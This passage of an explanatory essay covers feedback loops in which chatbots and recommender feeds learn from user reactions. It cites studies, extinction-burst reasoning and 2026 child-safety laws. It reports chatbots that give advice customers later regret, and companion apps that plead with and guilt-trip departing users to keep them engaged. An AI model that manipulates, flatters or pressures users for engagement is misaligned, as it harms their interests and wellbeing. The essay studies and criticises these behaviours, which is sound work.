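| Actual benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, so a company that compared only immediate ratings would have missed the difference. The benefit score was −1 for a product that didn't meet the person's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and higher for cheaper products that did meet it. The immediate-rating chatbot therefore left people slightly worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing.

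This is good evidence for cases where the quality of advice soon becomes clear, but many consequences take longer to appear or are harder to recognise. Delayed ratings should help more with the actions that users in Sharma and colleagues' study regretted than with the false beliefs they didn't notice.

Farquhar and colleagues argue against using this kind of feedback for future systems with superhuman abilities, because it rewards strategies that nobody understands as long as the outcomes look good. Their loan experiment supports this concern. The simulator used by Liang and colleagues already addresses part of it. It works out the facts about a product without seeing what the chatbot said, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them. But the simulated customer still acts on the chatbot's advice. This does little harm when the outcome is whether a television has the right screen, but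 it could matter when the advice changes what the customer wants.

### Ratings from other people

A developer can also ignore users' reactions and ask other people to rate the answers. The user's approval then no longer trains the chatbot, although the chatbot can still influence the user. Outsiders may also be less inclined to take the user's side, as the Reddit readers were in the study by Cheng and colleagues.

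But outsiders know less about the person's situation, and may also prefer a confident or pleasant answer. Mixing their judgments with users' reactions may not be enough either, as the repeated goodbyes from Meta's chatbot suggest. A developer who trains on outsiders' judgments but chooses between versions by how many users return would still be selecting for users' reactions.

### Ranking by what people say they want

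A feed could show people what they say they want, even if they click on other things. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this idea with 806 Twitter users. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. For each tweet, they asked whether the person wanted to see more like it.

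The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24) than the most recent tweets did. People liked the algorithm's choices slightly more overall, but liked its political tweets less. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so what holds people's attention can differ from what they say they want.

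The researchers then simulated a feed of the ten tweets that each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Choosing the less hostile tweet when two were equally wanted greatly reduced hostility without giving people more tweets from their own side.

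These results come from about twenty tweets per person and a feed that nobody used, so they can't show how people would react over several months. Milli and colleagues mention that a study of Facebook found the opposite for race and religion, where ranking by stated preferences showed people less content from their own group. The side effects may therefore depend on which groups a platform looks at.

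Other projects ask people about broader aims. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), researchers re-ranked people's feeds by the values they wanted to see, and the new order was unrelated to the old one. *Bonsai* (2025) builds feeds around users' stated goals and describes earlier work in which moving antidemocratic posts down the feed reduced partisan animosity without making the experience worse. But neither approach fully escapes the loop, because a feed can change what people say they want as well as what they click.

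### What users can do

Limits that people set for themselves reduced phone use in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. There is less evidence for break reminders. The closest test is the Chinese video app's sleep campaign, which increased late-night use, but its reminders were entertaining videos. A plain notice kept out of the recommender could work better, but many users might learn to dismiss it unread.

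Users can also stop rewarding behaviour they dislike. One of the pleas that De Freitas and colleagues tested included the words "I exist solely for you, remember?" Closing the app without answering is probably the best way for a user to discourage such pleas, since even an angry reply can count as engagement. But when a model is trained on many users' responses together, one person's silence will make little difference, and a developer can do far more by changing the reward.

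### Why pressure may rise before it falls

During extinction, when an act is no longer rewarded, it may at first become more frequent or more intense, which psychologists call an extinction burst. For example, a child in a supermarket may scream louder when the usual tantrum fails, and the screaming should fade only if the parent doesn't give in.

Escalation in a program would need a different explanation. In the simple model, plain replies kept 20% of people in the conversation, mild pleas 30% and strong pleas 50%. Suppose people start ignoring mild pleas, so that these also keep only 20%. The program would then use mild pleas less often, but its use of strong pleas would grow slightly faster than before, because they would still keep 50% of people while the average reply would keep fewer than it used to.

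If strong pleas also dropped to 20%, all three replies would work equally well and their shares would stop changing on average. Pleading would fade only if people stayed less often after a plea than after a plain reply. Developers could speed this up by rewarding friendly goodbyes, much as parent training combines ignoring tantrums with praising better behaviour.

The closest evidence from real AI systems concerns people who stopped getting the response they were used to. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes how changes in a companion's behaviour could distress users who were used to its affection. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, an update changed the personality that made a companion recognisable. Some users also kept track of things they cared about for a companion that kept forgetting them.

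This extra effort might resemble an extinction burst, but people may just have wanted the companion to remember. Neither study tested whether users wrote more at first and then less, so neither shows that such bursts happen with AI systems. A developer who makes a chatbot less affectionate should still expect some protests. Restoring its old manner whenever people complain could teach them to complain.

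### Laws and court rulings

Most of the new rules protect children. They mainly restrict features that outsiders can see, such as autoplay or flattery, and do less to regulate what a company rewards in training.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Part of the loop it affects |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | The child's use: a break reminder every three hours |
| California SB 1119 | Starts in January 2027, mostly from July | The child's use: time limits. The chatbot's adaptation: no lasting memory by default |
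| California SB 976 | Enforceable after an August ruling | The feed's adaptation: no algorithmic recommendations to minors without parental consent |
| California AB 1709 | Signed in September | The feed's effect on under-16s: no infinite scroll or autoplay |
| New York S9051B | Starts on January 1, 2027 | The chatbot's effect on minors: no flattery or claims to have emotions |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force, but findings against TikTok are preliminary | The feed's reward: less reliance on viewing time |

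California's existing reminder rule applies when an operator knows that a user is a minor. Its replacement, SB 1119, requires operators to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Operators that let children use a chatbot must also assess its risks before release and undergo independent audits. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported SB 1119. A separate social media law, AB 1709, lets companies either remove the listed features for under-16s or keep those users off the platform.

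New York's law comes closest to banning the companion app's pleas. The sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness and make young users feel guilty to keep them on longer (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). The state can seek damages or have a chatbot shut down (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law builds on New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which deals with addictive social media features (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

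In February 2026, the European Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll and other features could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November, it addressed how the feed learns what to recommend. Regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to users' explicit preferences. They also found that TikTok's "not interested" button did little to reduce harmful recommendations (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). TikTok rejects both sets of findings, and the Commission has yet to make a final decision.

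Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that European officials described the November case as their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. Milli and colleagues' simulation suggests that moving away from these recommendations could make feeds less angry, but users might also see less from people they disagree with.

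American courts have also begun to treat design as separate from content, as in *K.G.M. v. Meta*. In August 2026, a federal judge refused requests by Google, TikTok and Meta to block California's SB 976 (MediaPost, *California Can Enforce Social Media Recommendation Restrictions, Judge Says*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026), the judge reasoned that a personalised feed isn't protected speech because it is a "mirror" of the user's own interests. The dispute was still going on in September.

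Some of the rules haven't started, so their effects can't be measured yet. For the California rules already in force, the reports describe duties and legal arguments but give no figures on children's use or wellbeing. Researchers could compare users just under 18 with those just over 18 before and after a rule starts. If a reminder works, use should fall more in the younger group. To learn whether the reminder also weakened the loop, they would need to check whether later versions of the chatbot or feed behaved differently.

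### Objections from autonomy and useful personalisation

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that such rules take choices away from young people. It objects to preventing teenagers from receiving recommended posts by other users (Mackey, 2026, *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*). It also opposed AB 1709, saying the law defines addictive features so broadly that it would amount to a social media ban for under-16s and cut them off from essential information.

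This objection is strongest against rules that keep people from material they want. It is weaker against a ban on apps guilt-tripping users who have said goodbye, because the ban limits the app and leaves the person free to stay. Self-imposed limits also fit well with autonomy, because they let people act on decisions they have already made. The judge's comparison with a mirror is less helpful here. Restricting a feed that only reflects a teenager's interests seems to restrict the teenager, but if the feed also changes those interests, following them does not always respect a free choice.

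A broad rule against personalisation can remove its benefits along with its harms. A tutor that remembers a pupil's mistakes can help more than one that starts afresh each day, and pupils need encouragement. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-protection nonprofit, told Levy that New York's law does not clearly separate ordinary responsiveness from banned behaviour. Companies might respond by making chatbots for children blander than the law requires.

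Changes to training could be more precise than rules about visible features. In the news-site simulation, the path-specific objective slowed the drift in readers' interests while recommendations stayed about as accurate, so the site could still suit each reader. But it is easier for a regulator to check whether an app has autoplay than to check what its training rewards. Until companies let outsiders inspect their training, lawmakers will probably keep relying on rules about visible features.
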